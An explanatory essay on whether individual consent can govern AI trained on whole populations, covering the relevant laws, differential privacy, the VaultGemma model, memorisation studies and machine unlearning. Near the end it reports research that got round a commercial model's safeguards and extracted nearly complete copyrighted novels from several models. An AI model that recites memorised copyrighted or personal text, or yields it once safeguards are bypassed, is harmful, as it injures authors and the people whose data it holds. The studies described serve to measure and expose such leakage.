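# Can Individual Consent Govern AI That Learns from Whole Populations?

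## What the law lets a person refuse, and what a model learns

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains once on very broad data and then adapts to many uses. The best-known are the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their training data consists largely of things that people wrote, photographed or recorded for other reasons, and few of those people agreed to this use. Copyright, data protection, biometric law and likeness law give individuals some power to object, mainly by letting them permit or refuse the use of something that comes from them. Whether such permission can govern a technology that learns from whole populations is now contested in law and AI policy.

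A model's contributors are the people whose writing, images, voice or personal data is in its training data. Non-contributors have nothing in the training data, but the model's use still affects them.

### Making a foundation model

Developers start building a model by collecting and copying material. They send out crawlers, programs that visit web pages and save their contents, or use pages that others have already crawled. A common source is Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion pages, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). Developers also license archives from publishers, draw on their own customers' data and, in some cases, download books from pirate libraries. Some take more care, such as the developers of Olmo, a language model trained on a curated and ethically collected dataset. But most large-scale training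 still uses mass-collected data with little regard to licences, according to *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026).

Developers run raw web text through automated filters that remove duplicates, error messages, menus and buttons, then merge what remains with other datasets. The filtering sometimes deletes the author's name too, and each step creates more copies of the text.

Training then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers, also called weights) so that it predicts its training data better. A modern language model has billions of parameters, which start out random. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model predicts each token from the tokens before it. The training program compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the parameters to make the right token slightly more likely. The Copyright Office illustrates this with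 a line from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Training on it makes "people" a little likelier after "There are few". Training on a line from a Lemony Snicket novel, "There are few sights sadder than a ruined book", adjusts the same parameters to make "sights" likelier.

When many texts change a model in similar ways, their effects add up and the model learns a population regularity, which is a pattern that holds across many people's data and that the model would learn without any one person's data. English word order and the usual tone of a complaint to a landlord are both examples. Image generators learn similarly from captioned pictures.

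The developer then adapts the general model with a smaller amount of selected data, for instance so that it follows instructions or summarises documents. Other firms may train it further. Meta published the weights of its Llama 3 models, and Perplexity and Nvidia trained them further to make their own models. Companies that take over a finished model often have no access to the original dataset, as Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) point out in *Can AI be Consentful?*, so they cannot easily ask the people in it for consent.

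Finally, the model produces output. A user types a request, and the software around the model passes it on, filters the answer and sometimes runs a web search so that the model can use pages that weren't in its training data. Retrieving those pages makes copies too. Someone who has kept their writing out of the training data may still have it used in an answer.

Legal scholars cut the process finer; Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, count eight stages. For consent, three points matter, because each can affect a person differently:

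- The copying. A developer who downloads a work has copied it, and the Copyright Office's view is that deleting the file after training does not alter the question of infringement.
- The trained model. It is a long list of numbers, which may or may not still hold anything recognisable from a given contributor. The Office considers that copying those numbers infringes copyright only where the model has memorised a substantial part of a work's protected expression. Memorisation here means the ability to reproduce particular training material, as opposed to general patterns.
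- The output. A chatbot may print a passage very close to someone's article, a voice generator may imitate a singer, and a hiring tool may rank an applicant who has no connection to the training data at all.

### What each body of law lets a person refuse

Copyright lets the owner of a work decide who may copy, distribute, perform, display or adapt it. It protects the author's expression, but anyone may use the facts and ideas in the work.

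Data protection law governs the use of information about an identifiable person, whoever recorded it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is one of six legal grounds for using such information, so a person can withhold permission outright only where an organisation relies on consent.

Biometric law restricts the creation of biometric templates, which are numerical descriptions of a face, voice or fingerprint used to recognise an individual. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview AI, a company that scraped face images from across the internet, under Illinois's biometric statute. The settlement bars the company from offering its products to private firms and individuals anywhere in the United States (King and Meinhardt, 2024, *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*).

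Likeness law lets a person refuse the commercial use of their face or voice. In the United States it is mostly state law. A federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, would require online platforms to remove AI-made images that the person portrayed had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Lawmakers were still debating the bill in late November 2026, according to Galindo's *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act* (2026).

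A person can become entitled to use someone else's material through a licence or an exception. A licence is permission from the rightholder, usually on stated terms and often for a price. An exception makes the use lawful without permission. EU copyright law has a text and data mining exception, which allows copying for automated analysis unless the rightholder has reserved that use. American developers rely on fair use, a defence that courts apply case by case, weighing four factors.

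Rules also differ in whether they forbid a use until the person agrees (opt-in) or allow it until the person objects (opt-out). India's data protection act is close to pure opt-in. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it requires consent to be a clear affirmative action, and an organisation that wants to train a model on data it gathered for another purpose needs fresh consent unless one of the uses listed in the act applies. The GDPR's legitimate-interests ground lets an organisation use personal data without consent after weighing its own interest against the person's, and the person may then object. On 21 October 2026 the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position that would amend the GDPR to apply this ground expressly to AI training. The change is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, according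 to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

### Ana's posts, photos and podcast

Ana, an imaginary contributor, has written 500 posts on a public forum. At about 200 tokens each, they total about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. She has also recorded a podcast and uploaded holiday photos that show her friends.

Ana's posts fall mainly under copyright, because she wrote them, and data protection, because they contain information about her and may carry her name. The podcast involves all four bodies of law. She has rights in the recording and in the personal information she mentions on it, and software could turn her voice into a template for recognising her or into a digital replica, a realistic computer-made imitation.

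The photos are harder because Ana holds the copyright and can license them, but she cannot give away her friends' data protection and biometric rights in their faces. A developer who wanted everyone's agreement would have to identify and find each person pictured. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which online platforms want to share users' images with a start-up for training, and treats finding everyone whose consent is needed as nearly impossible. Ana also cannot rely on her own refusal being respected. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), a study of image-and-text datasets scraped from the web, found that they handled owners' consent inconsistently.

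### The argument against relying on individual consent

Critics of the present approach come from copyright, privacy and AI ethics, and their arguments differ. Their combined case has five premises.

1. These laws protect people mainly by letting each person decide about what comes from them. In data protection the habit goes back to the early 1970s, when a US government code set out fair practices for organisations that kept records on citizens. A record has one subject, and that subject could learn of it, correct it and prevent its use for something else. Copyright likewise starts from a single work and its owner. The legal scholar Daniel Solove has called the result "privacy self-management", because the work of exercising the rights falls on each individual.

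2. A model learns mostly population regularities. Developers want a model that copes with text it has never seen, and a store of old documents would not do that. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, pointed out to the Copyright Office that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion take up about 4 gigabytes, while the smallest version of its training set holds around 80,000 gigabytes of pictures. A file one twenty-thousandth the size cannot contain them all. "Mostly" matters in this premise, however: Cooper and Grimmelmann note that the patterns a model learns run from the very abstract to the very specific, and that at the specific end the pattern simply is the memorised material.

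3. So one refusal changes almost nothing. Suppose that a developer honours Ana's objection and deletes all 500 posts. Google researchers reported in 2022 that they had trained a language model on more than 2 billion documents. If each post counts as one document, Ana's refusal would remove one document in four million, and the model would still learn how people write on forums. (Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what an algorithm outputs, allows a more exact statement of the point.) Many people refusing together could have an effect that none of them has alone, though developers can sometimes manage with much less data. Cornell researchers trained an image model on about 70 million openly licensed pictures, under 3% of the number behind Stable Diffusion 2, and reported comparable performance.

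4. The model also affects people who gave nothing. Once a model has learned a pattern from its contributors, its users can apply that pattern to anyone. King and Meinhardt observe that AI systems can affect people whose data was never in the training set and who have never used the system. A person who has never posted a word online may apply for a job and have the application sorted by software that learned from other people's careers what a promising candidate looks like. That person had no chance to refuse the training, because none of the data was theirs.

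5. Consent to training cannot meet the conditions that make consent valid, such as being specific, informed and open to withdrawal. Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of a voice actor who agrees to audiobook narration, when the same model could produce a political endorsement in that actor's voice. Ana would face the same problem with her podcast. Nor could she fully take her agreement back, since removing one person's influence from a finished model is technically hard and may require training it again. They add that agreeing now can narrow a person's choices later, when a lender or an employer acts on what a system predicts. Age makes matters worse, as *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) shows for models that learn from brain recordings: developers can train them on decades of public datasets, which researchers collected for different purposes and under different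 consent terms.

The conclusion is that individual consent cannot govern such systems by itself.

Two separate complaints support this conclusion. The first four premises together are about power. Ana may refuse, but her refusal neither changes the model nor protects anyone else from it. The fifth is about validity, and it would stand even if every contributor's data made a large difference to the model. A critic could therefore accept either complaint and reject the other. They also call for different remedies. If the problem is that single refusals are too small, people might pool them through a union or a licensing body and bargain as a group. Pooling does not obviously help if nobody, alone or in a group, can know what they are agreeing to.

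The words "by itself" also limit the conclusion. Consent may work well for some uses, such as a replica of Ana's voice, where one identifiable person is at stake and the developer knows whom to ask. The conclusion is only that individual choices do not add up to control over the whole. King and Meinhardt, who want both stronger opt-in rules and new intermediaries to act for individuals, quote the legal theorist Salomé Viljoen, who similarly argues that data governance needs collective institutions and that more rights for individual data subjects will not be enough.

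The critics' complaint about power depends largely on whether a model trained with Ana's posts behaves almost exactly like one trained without them, which researchers can measure. If the two models differ more than that, her refusal matters more than the critics allow.

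## How much one person's data changes a model

Suppose researchers survey 1,000 smokers and find that 150 have lung cancer, a rate of 15%. If one of the 150 withdraws and the researchers delete that record, the rate becomes 149 out of 999, or 14.9%. An insurer would draw the same conclusion about smokers from either figure and charge all of them more, including the one who withdrew.

A study's findings can affect people whose data it did not use. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise because of what a study found. They rise whether or not her data is in the study. The finding may also help her, if it persuades her to stop smoking. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of the first Cancer Prevention Study, which followed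 volunteers from 1952 to 1972 and established the link between smoking and cancer. That link also supports inferences about the cancer risk of a chain smoker born in 1990, whose data cannot have been in the study.

The findings in these studies are patterns across a population, and one person's refusal barely changes them, as premises 2 and 3 of the critics' argument would predict. A language model has billions of parameters rather than the survey's single percentage, and nobody can tell by looking at them how far deleting one person's data shifts them. Differential privacy, which Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, lets researchers limit that shift and state the limit as a number.

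### The definition

Take an algorithm M that turns a dataset into a result. Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, call M differentially private if the following holds for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's records, and for every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

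- M's result can be a single percentage or the whole list of parameters in a trained model.
- D and D′ are two versions of the dataset, one with the person's records and one without. The rule must hold whichever version comes first, so the records can neither raise nor lower the probability of a result by much.
- S is any set of results that someone might care about, such as all the models that would give out Ana's address.
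- Pr is probability. It comes only from random choices that M makes while it runs.
- ε (epsilon) sets the limit. The number e is about 2.718, and e^ε is the largest factor by which one person's records can multiply the probability of a result. At ε = 0 the factor is 1 and the records make no difference.
- δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure, roughly the probability that the protection turns out weaker than ε.

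M has to involve chance because exact answers can reveal information about individuals. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues imagine a statistics office that publishes the number of 52-year-old women in its data. The number is 523 with one woman's record and 522 without it. A reader who already knows about the other 522 can work out her age. If the office adds random noise to the count, it could publish 523 with or without her record. The remaining question is how much more likely that result is with her record than without it.

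For a simple count, adding a standard kind of noise with a spread of 1/ε is enough. In the smokers' survey at ε = 0.1, the published number of cancer cases would be within 14 of the true 150 about three times in four. An error of that size hides any one smoker's contribution but leaves the link between smoking and cancer clear.

Suppose Ana fears that a lender will turn her down, and the chance of this is 10% if her record stays out of a dataset. Ignoring the tiny δ, an analysis with ε = 0.1 caps the chance at about 11% if her record is included. With ε = 2, the cap is about 74%. With ε = 3, the formula gives a figure above 100%, which sets no useful limit. The actual change may be far smaller than these caps allow.

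Kifer, Messing and colleagues offer another way to judge ε, based on how often someone studying the published result could detect that Ana's data went into it while accepting a 5% rate of false alarms. At ε = 0.5 this person can detect a real participant at most about 8% of the time, and at ε = 1 about 14%. By ε = 3 the limit reaches 100%, and the guarantee offers almost no protection.

The ε values of separate analyses add up, so if ten companies each train a model on Ana's record at ε = 2, the combined guarantee may be as weak as ε = 20. But each guarantee holds whatever people later do with the result, as long as they don't go back to the original data. If another firm adapted the model to a purpose nobody foresaw, the limit on the effect of Ana's record would still hold, although her consent would not carry over so easily.

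### Why useful statistics reveal things about people

Differential privacy limits only how much a person's own record can change the result. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stronger standard, under which nobody could learn anything about an individual from a statistical database that they could not learn without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful database can meet that standard.

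In their example, the exact height of the American radio host Terry Gross is a secret. A database lists the average height of women by nationality, and a snoop has heard that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The snoop learns little from the tip alone but can work out her height by combining it with the database.

Dwork and Naor's proof generalises the trick. A useful database must answer some questions whose answers its readers could not have predicted, and those answers can serve as the key to a code. Somebody who knows the data could scramble a secret with that key and give the scrambled text to a snoop, who could not read it until the database published its answers. Adding noise to the answers does not prevent this, because the proof uses a coding method that tolerates errors. Dwork and Naor write that "the obstacle is usefulness itself", since a database that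 published nothing, or only random numbers, would be safe but pointless.

Dwork and Naor concede that their snoop is arguably contrived. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2012) argue in *Inferential or Differential* that in real life the tip itself often discloses the private information, so the theorem's practical importance is unclear. In their example, anyone who learns that a person takes HIV tests ten times more often than average has already invaded that person's privacy, whatever the average is. This is a fair criticism of the snoop example, but the insurer in the smokers' survey needs only the ordinary knowledge that a customer smokes.

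The snoop learns Terry Gross's height even if she isn't in the database, so withholding her consent would have made no difference. Dwork and Naor give this as the reason for moving from an absolute standard to a relative one, which compares what happens with a person's record to what happens without it.

### Secrets from you and secrets about you

Critics of differential privacy have sometimes mistaken this limit for a flaw. In *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, Mittal describes an attack on location data from the social network Gowalla. Mittal and two co-authors used what they knew about a user's friendships to infer, from differentially private answers, where the user had been. They argued that the guarantee assumes that people's records are unrelated, which they rarely are.

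Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, replied in the comments that the method assumes no such thing. He wrote that it conceals the data that comes *from* each individual, not the data *about* each individual. If only your own data can reveal a secret, you can keep it by withholding that data. Withholding your data does not protect a secret about you if other people's data reveals it. Mittal agreed that the distinction was useful, but thought that secrets of the second kind dominate in social, communications and genetic data. Engineers who apply the method without noticing this may give users less protection than those users expect.

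*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2019) makes this distinction precise. Ada and her son Byron are thinking of joining a survey about a genetic disease. The organisers will publish the results with differential privacy. Byron inherited some of Ada's genes, so his record also contains information about her. Ada's genes can therefore affect the published results through both her own record and Byron's.

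Tschantz and colleagues then consider two interventions. Changing only Ada's record would alter the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. Changing Ada's genes, and so Byron's too, would alter both records and raise the limit to e^(2ε). Differential privacy at level ε therefore limits how much one record can affect the results, but not what a reader can learn about a person, which also depends on everybody else's records. If Ada stays out and Byron takes part, the survey can still reveal something about her.

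People disagree about whether such an inference is a privacy violation. Wang and colleagues imagine a hospital database in which 99 of the 100 women in Alice's postcode have HIV. Even without Alice's record, a reader can infer with high confidence that she has it. Adding noise doesn't prevent this when the group is large. By their formulas, with 1,000 women and ε = 0.1, a rate calculated from the noisy answers would typically be within about two percentage points of the true one. They hold the hospital responsible, since Alice trusted it with her data and it decides what to publish.

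Dwork and Roth (2014) argue in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* that a study has not leaked a smoker's information if it affects the smoker in the same way whether or not the smoker took part. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues agree, and count an unwanted inference as a breach only when the person's own data caused it. Otherwise, they argue, every discovery about human beings would be a breach. Kifer, Messing and colleagues grant that the person concerned may experience it differently. Researchers have found that Facebook "likes" correlate with sexual orientation and political views, and users whose likes are public may well feel exposed when somebody infers these things about them.

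The dispute is mostly about what the publisher owes Alice. On either view, she cannot protect herself by withholding her record, and a right to refuse only lets her withhold it.

### Clipping and noise in training

Engineers can train a language model under the same definition. In ordinary training, the program averages the parameter changes it proposes for each text over a large batch. Private training adds two operations:

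1. Clipping. The program shrinks any proposed change that exceeds a fixed size down to that size, so that no piece of text, however unusual, can push the model further than the limit.
2. Noise. The program adds random numbers to the batch's combined change, on a scale set by the clipping limit, and so blurs whatever any single text contributed.

Separate software adds up the cost of every training step and reports a total ε and δ.

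Clipping alone is not enough to stop a model from revealing personal details repeated in its training text. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) gave four small models further training on text containing email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between one and 50 times. With clipping alone, it took more repetitions for the models to reveal these details, but by 50 repetitions three of the four revealed at least half of them. When the researchers also added noise, at ε = 5, they recovered none from any model.

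A Google team has trained a language model this way from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 13 trillion tokens, the same data Google used for its Gemma 2 models. The team packed the text into sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the guarantee for each sequence is ε ≤ 2, with δ below about one in 9 billion.

The model could learn despite the noise because each training step combined many sequences. The training set held roughly 12.7 billion sequences, and each of the 100,000 steps drew on about 518,000 of them, so training used each sequence about four times. In any one direction, the noise had a spread of about 0.6 times the largest push a single sequence could give. One sequence's push hardly stands out from noise of that size, but half a million sequences pushing the same way overwhelm it, so the procedure favours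 patterns that many texts share.

Sinha and colleagues tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50, exactly or nearly so. They detected none, but every version of Gemma with ordinary training showed some.

They also compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a newer Google model of the same size that was not trained privately, and with GPT-2, a somewhat larger model from 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

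| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues estimate the gap at roughly five years of progress. Their result is good evidence for premise 2, because training that limited the effect of every sequence still produced a working language model. Much of what such models can do must therefore depend on patterns that many texts share.

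It is harder to tell from the table how much of an ordinary model's ability depends on particular texts, because noise also slows the learning of common patterns, and Gemma 3 differs from VaultGemma in its data and training recipe as well as in privacy. Still, the largest gap between the two models is in general knowledge, where the answer to a question may appear in only a handful of documents.

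### What private training costs

Later work supports this. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write encyclopaedia articles from a title alone, then used software to split each article into claims and check them against Wikipedia. On AI topics, 43% of the claims made by VaultGemma, a differentially private model, were correct, against 52% for Gemma 3 1B. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 40% and Gemma 3 1B scored 50%. GPT-2 scored 39% on the science topics, although it was released before any of the Wikipedia articles on them existed.

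Ramesh and colleagues found that private training also led models to state falsehoods in place of rare facts they had missed. When they gave an older model further training with noise, its predictions became flatter. The model spread probability over more possible next words, and some of the extra words were wrong.

In another experiment, they trained copies of GPT-2 on invented facts of the form "the capital of X is Y" about fictional places. Without differential privacy, a copy already trained on English text recalled facts that appeared only once in each pass through the data. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of them, even when each fact appeared 60 times per pass and 900 times over the whole run. The experiment was tiny, and a small dataset has fewer examples to outweigh the noise added for privacy, so the thresholds would be different for a model the size of VaultGemma.

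Noor and colleagues found that models lost some ability at ordinary tasks too, by an amount that varied from model to model.

These results also qualify premise 3. If private training tends to lose facts that appear in few documents, those documents probably do matter to an ordinary model. Suppose Ana is one of three people who wrote about a flood in her village. Her refusal could well decide whether an ordinary model can describe the flood, although it would make no difference to how well the model writes English. Premise 3 is strongest for common knowledge and general skills, and weakens as the subject gets rarer.

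### Ana's hundred sequences

VaultGemma's guarantee of ε = 2 covers one sequence at a time. Dwork and Naor show that if ε limits the effect of one record, then c × ε limits the combined effect of a group of c records. The same arithmetic applies to one person with many records. Ana's 500 posts come to about 100,000 tokens, or about 100 sequences if placed end to end, so her basic group bound is 100 × 2, or ε = 200.

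The corresponding factor, e^200, has 87 digits. It would allow an event with a 10% chance to become almost certain, so the guarantee is worthless to Ana.

Ana's posts could also appear in more than 100 sequences. Google's software packed several short documents into one sequence, so if each post was packed with other people's text, her posts could be spread over 500 sequences or more. The training mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources, and each copy counts as a separate sequence under the guarantee.

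Ana's posts may still have had little effect on VaultGemma. They would make up less than one part in 100 million of the training data, and the group bound describes the worst case. A finer analysis might produce a much smaller bound. But the published guarantee does not establish premise 3 for a whole person, and an ordinary model has no such guarantee.

Kifer, Messing and colleagues think the proper standard is to protect everything a person contributed, and that protecting single actions is a compromise. In one release of data about links shared on Facebook, the company protected single actions but set the limit low enough that 99% of users got close to protection for everything they contributed. The remaining 1% were the most active users, and might include a prolific poster like Ana.

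Engineers could protect all of Ana's text at ε = 2 by tightening the limit to 0.02 for each of her 100 sequences, which would need much more noise, or by keeping only a fixed amount of text from each person. The second method requires them to know who wrote what. Forum posts have usernames, but filtering may have removed them from the crawled text. Even then, the limit would cover only what Ana wrote. If dozens of people have repeated a story about her, the model can learn it from them.

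The weaker protection for groups is deliberate. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) lists it among the things a good definition should provide, as long as the protection fades gradually and by a known amount. If ε and δ were both zero, the researchers could delete the smokers one at a time without changing the odds of any result. The survey would then give the same results with no data as with 1,000 people, and the researchers would learn nothing from it. At ε = 0.1, each smoker has almost no effect, but the limit for all 1,000 together is ε = 100, which is effectively no limit. For the same reason, mass refusal could still change a model.

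### What remains of consent

Suppose engineers solved these problems and a developer trained an excellent model with ε = 0.1 for each person. Ana might then see terms and conditions like those in lecture slides from Columbia University, which request permission for a company to analyse her data at that level. Agreeing would raise the probability of any harm she fears by at most 11% of its original value. If Ana is concerned only about what the use of her posts might do to her, she has little reason to refuse.

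Dwork and Naor's reasoning also implies that if the model harms her, withholding her posts would hardly have helped. The stronger the guarantee, the less her refusal can do for her or anyone else.

Kifer, Messing and colleagues explain the guarantee of differential privacy by comparing a world where an analysis includes your data with one where the same analysis leaves it out. Differential privacy makes you almost indifferent between the two. But you might strongly prefer a third world in which nobody does the analysis, and withholding your own data won't prevent it.

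ε also doesn't measure a model's purpose. A developer could train one model to find tumours on scans and another to predict which tenants will complain to their landlords, and both could satisfy differential privacy at ε = 0.1. No value of ε would resolve tenants' objections to the second model, and they would have the same objections if none of their data had been used to train it. Dwork calls the choice of ε a social question, but a team at Google chose it for VaultGemma, and the people whose writing is in the training data had no part in the decision.

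## When a model keeps an individual's own material

Google's researchers detected no memorised text in VaultGemma, whose training limited how much any one sequence could influence the model. Ordinary training has no such limit, and some documents end up in a model's parameters almost word for word. These documents are the main exception to premise 2, which holds that a model learns mostly population regularities. If a model has kept some of Ana's material, her refusal would have made a difference.

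### Memory and prediction

A model that finishes a sentence correctly may have memorised the sentence, or may simply be good at English. One definition separates the two by comparing models trained with and without the text, much as differential privacy does. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give it in this form:

memorisation score = Pr[correct prediction, trained with the example] − Pr[correct prediction, trained without it]

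The sentence "Paris is the capital of France" scores close to 0, because a model can learn how it ends from thousands of other documents. If a model can complete Ana's phone number, the score is close to 1, because a model that had never seen the number would almost certainly get it wrong. A fact that only a few people have written down scores somewhere in between.

Researchers can't retrain a large model for every sentence in its data, so they usually test for memorisation through extraction, getting the model to reproduce the text. A long exact match is strong evidence of memorisation. Cooper (2026) explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that a short match may be a common phrase or may come from the user's own request. Cooper, a computer scientist who co-wrote several of the studies below, gives the usual minimum match length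 as 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how the length of the text a model must reproduce affects estimates of memorisation. They tested OLMo 2, whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated after the data ended. The model completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of the passages it had seen and about 1.8% of those it had not, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% was a single passage, which turned out to match text in the training data.

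A model can also pick up a plot or a style without the wording. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 continue the opening of *A Game of Thrones*. The model described a pale figure stepping out of the trees to face the same character as in the novel, and it used the novel's phrase "A shadow emerged from the". But it produced no long passage from the book, and the researchers scored the result as 0% extracted.

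### Which books the open models kept

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that language models can reproduce passages of their training data. They later showed that this is more likely with larger models and with text that appears repeatedly in the training data. Other researchers have since studied how much of a particular work a given model has memorized.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models with published weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers used for training. For overlapping passages throughout each book, they calculated the probability that a model, given 50 tokens, would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter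 than it sounds, because the model must give each correct token a probability of about 87% on average.

Most of the models had memorised almost nothing of most of the books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. It had memorised an average of only about 0.6% of passages across Books3, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages.

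The table shows how much of two books consists of passages that a model would reproduce at least once in 100 tries, or at least half the time. Developers trained all three models on Books3. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta over its training.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, 1 in 100 | *Harry Potter*, 1 in 2 | *Sandman Slim*, 1 in 100 | *Sandman Slim*, 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
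| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Repetition explains part of the difference, since popular books turn up in many copies and quotations. The seven largest models had all memorised the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both containing famous lines that web pages often quote. If Morrison's publisher had withheld the novel, those lines would probably still be in the models.

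Larger models also tend to memorise more. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 memorised far less than the 70-billion one, although the last column of the table shows that this pattern can fail for a single book. The developer's choices, such as whether to remove duplicates from the data, also affect how much a model memorises. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, against 6% and 4% for two Chinese models of similar size.

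Models are also more likely to memorize unusual examples. Triantafillou and colleagues imagine a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". Nothing else in the data would lead a model to call that cat a chair, so it can predict the label only by memorizing it. A model would have to memorize phone numbers and street addresses for the same reason.

A model is most likely to memorise a string that is rare in the world but frequent in its training data. Most of Ana's posts appear once and resemble millions of others. But if she signs all 500 posts with the same line and her phone number, the model is much more likely to memorise that signature than anything she wrote above it.

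Nobody can predict whether a model will memorise a particular book, and results differ even between books by the same author. Cooper and colleagues conclude from this that class actions, in which one lawsuit covers many people, suit memorisation claims badly because the facts differ for each author. Memorisation is one of the few issues in this subject where an individual complaint fits better than a collective one.

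### Commercial models

Companies add safeguards to commercial models to stop them reciting copyrighted text. Ahmed and colleagues tested four such models on thirteen books in August and September 2025, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. After getting round the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they obtained 95.8% of a Harry Potter book and over 94% each of *1984* and two books that are out of copyright. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 started reciting the Harry Potter book without the researchers having to get round any safeguards, and produced 76.8% and 70.3% of it. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4%.

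Most of the runs yielded 10% or less of the book, and one novel, *The Duchess War*, yielded nothing from any model. The researchers mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had already memorised, so their results can't be generalised to a typical book. They also used different settings for each model, so the percentages can't be used to rank the companies. All four models now have successors. The study does show that a commercial product with safeguards can still contain a nearly complete copy of somebody's novel.

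*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger but disputed claim that three commercial models, after further training on novels, reproduced up to 85–90% of other copyrighted books. Cooper objects that this figure counts any match of five words or more, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt. GPT-4.1's five words from *A Game of Thrones* would count. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, from which a capable model could rebuild short phrases. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the test on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how many matches arise without memorisation.

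The objection greatly weakens the headline number. When the models were trained on one author and tested on books by others, 77% of the matching words lay in runs of five to nine words, and under 6% in runs of 50 or more. Some of the finding survives, though, because in GPT-4o, runs of more than 50 words covered 69% of the children's novel *Coraline*, and neither coincidence nor a good summary can plausibly explain those.

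Even a sound measure of memorisation leaves open what it means for a model to keep a book. Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared each book with a newer one by the same author that Llama 3.1 70B could not have seen. They counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than anything in the newer book's own prose. On this test the model has memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but it would probably generate only 12.3% of the book within 100,000 tries. At a thousand tries a second, the least probable of the remaining passages would take several times the age of the universe to appear. Dan Brown might reasonably object to a model that holds two-thirds of his novel, even though a reader could get very little of the book from it. Courts have disagreed about whether a model that holds a work in this form contains a copy of it.

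### Taking a text back out

Suppose Ana asks a developer to delete her posts after training has finished. Deleting them from the dataset keeps them out of the next model but doesn't change the current one, because nobody can isolate one text's contribution to a parameter and subtract it (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*).

The sure way to remove the posts is exact retraining, in which the developer trains a new model from scratch without them. A single training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026). A developer might save up requests and retrain once for all of them. It could also plan for deletion from the start, such as by training each part of a system on a separate slice of the data, so that a request affects only one part. This planning does not help with a model that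 already exists, and Bogen and colleagues consider such methods very expensive at the scale of generative AI.

Retraining also depends on finding all of a person's material. If Ana wants her photos removed, the developer has to decide whether that includes family pictures and pictures where she is in the background.

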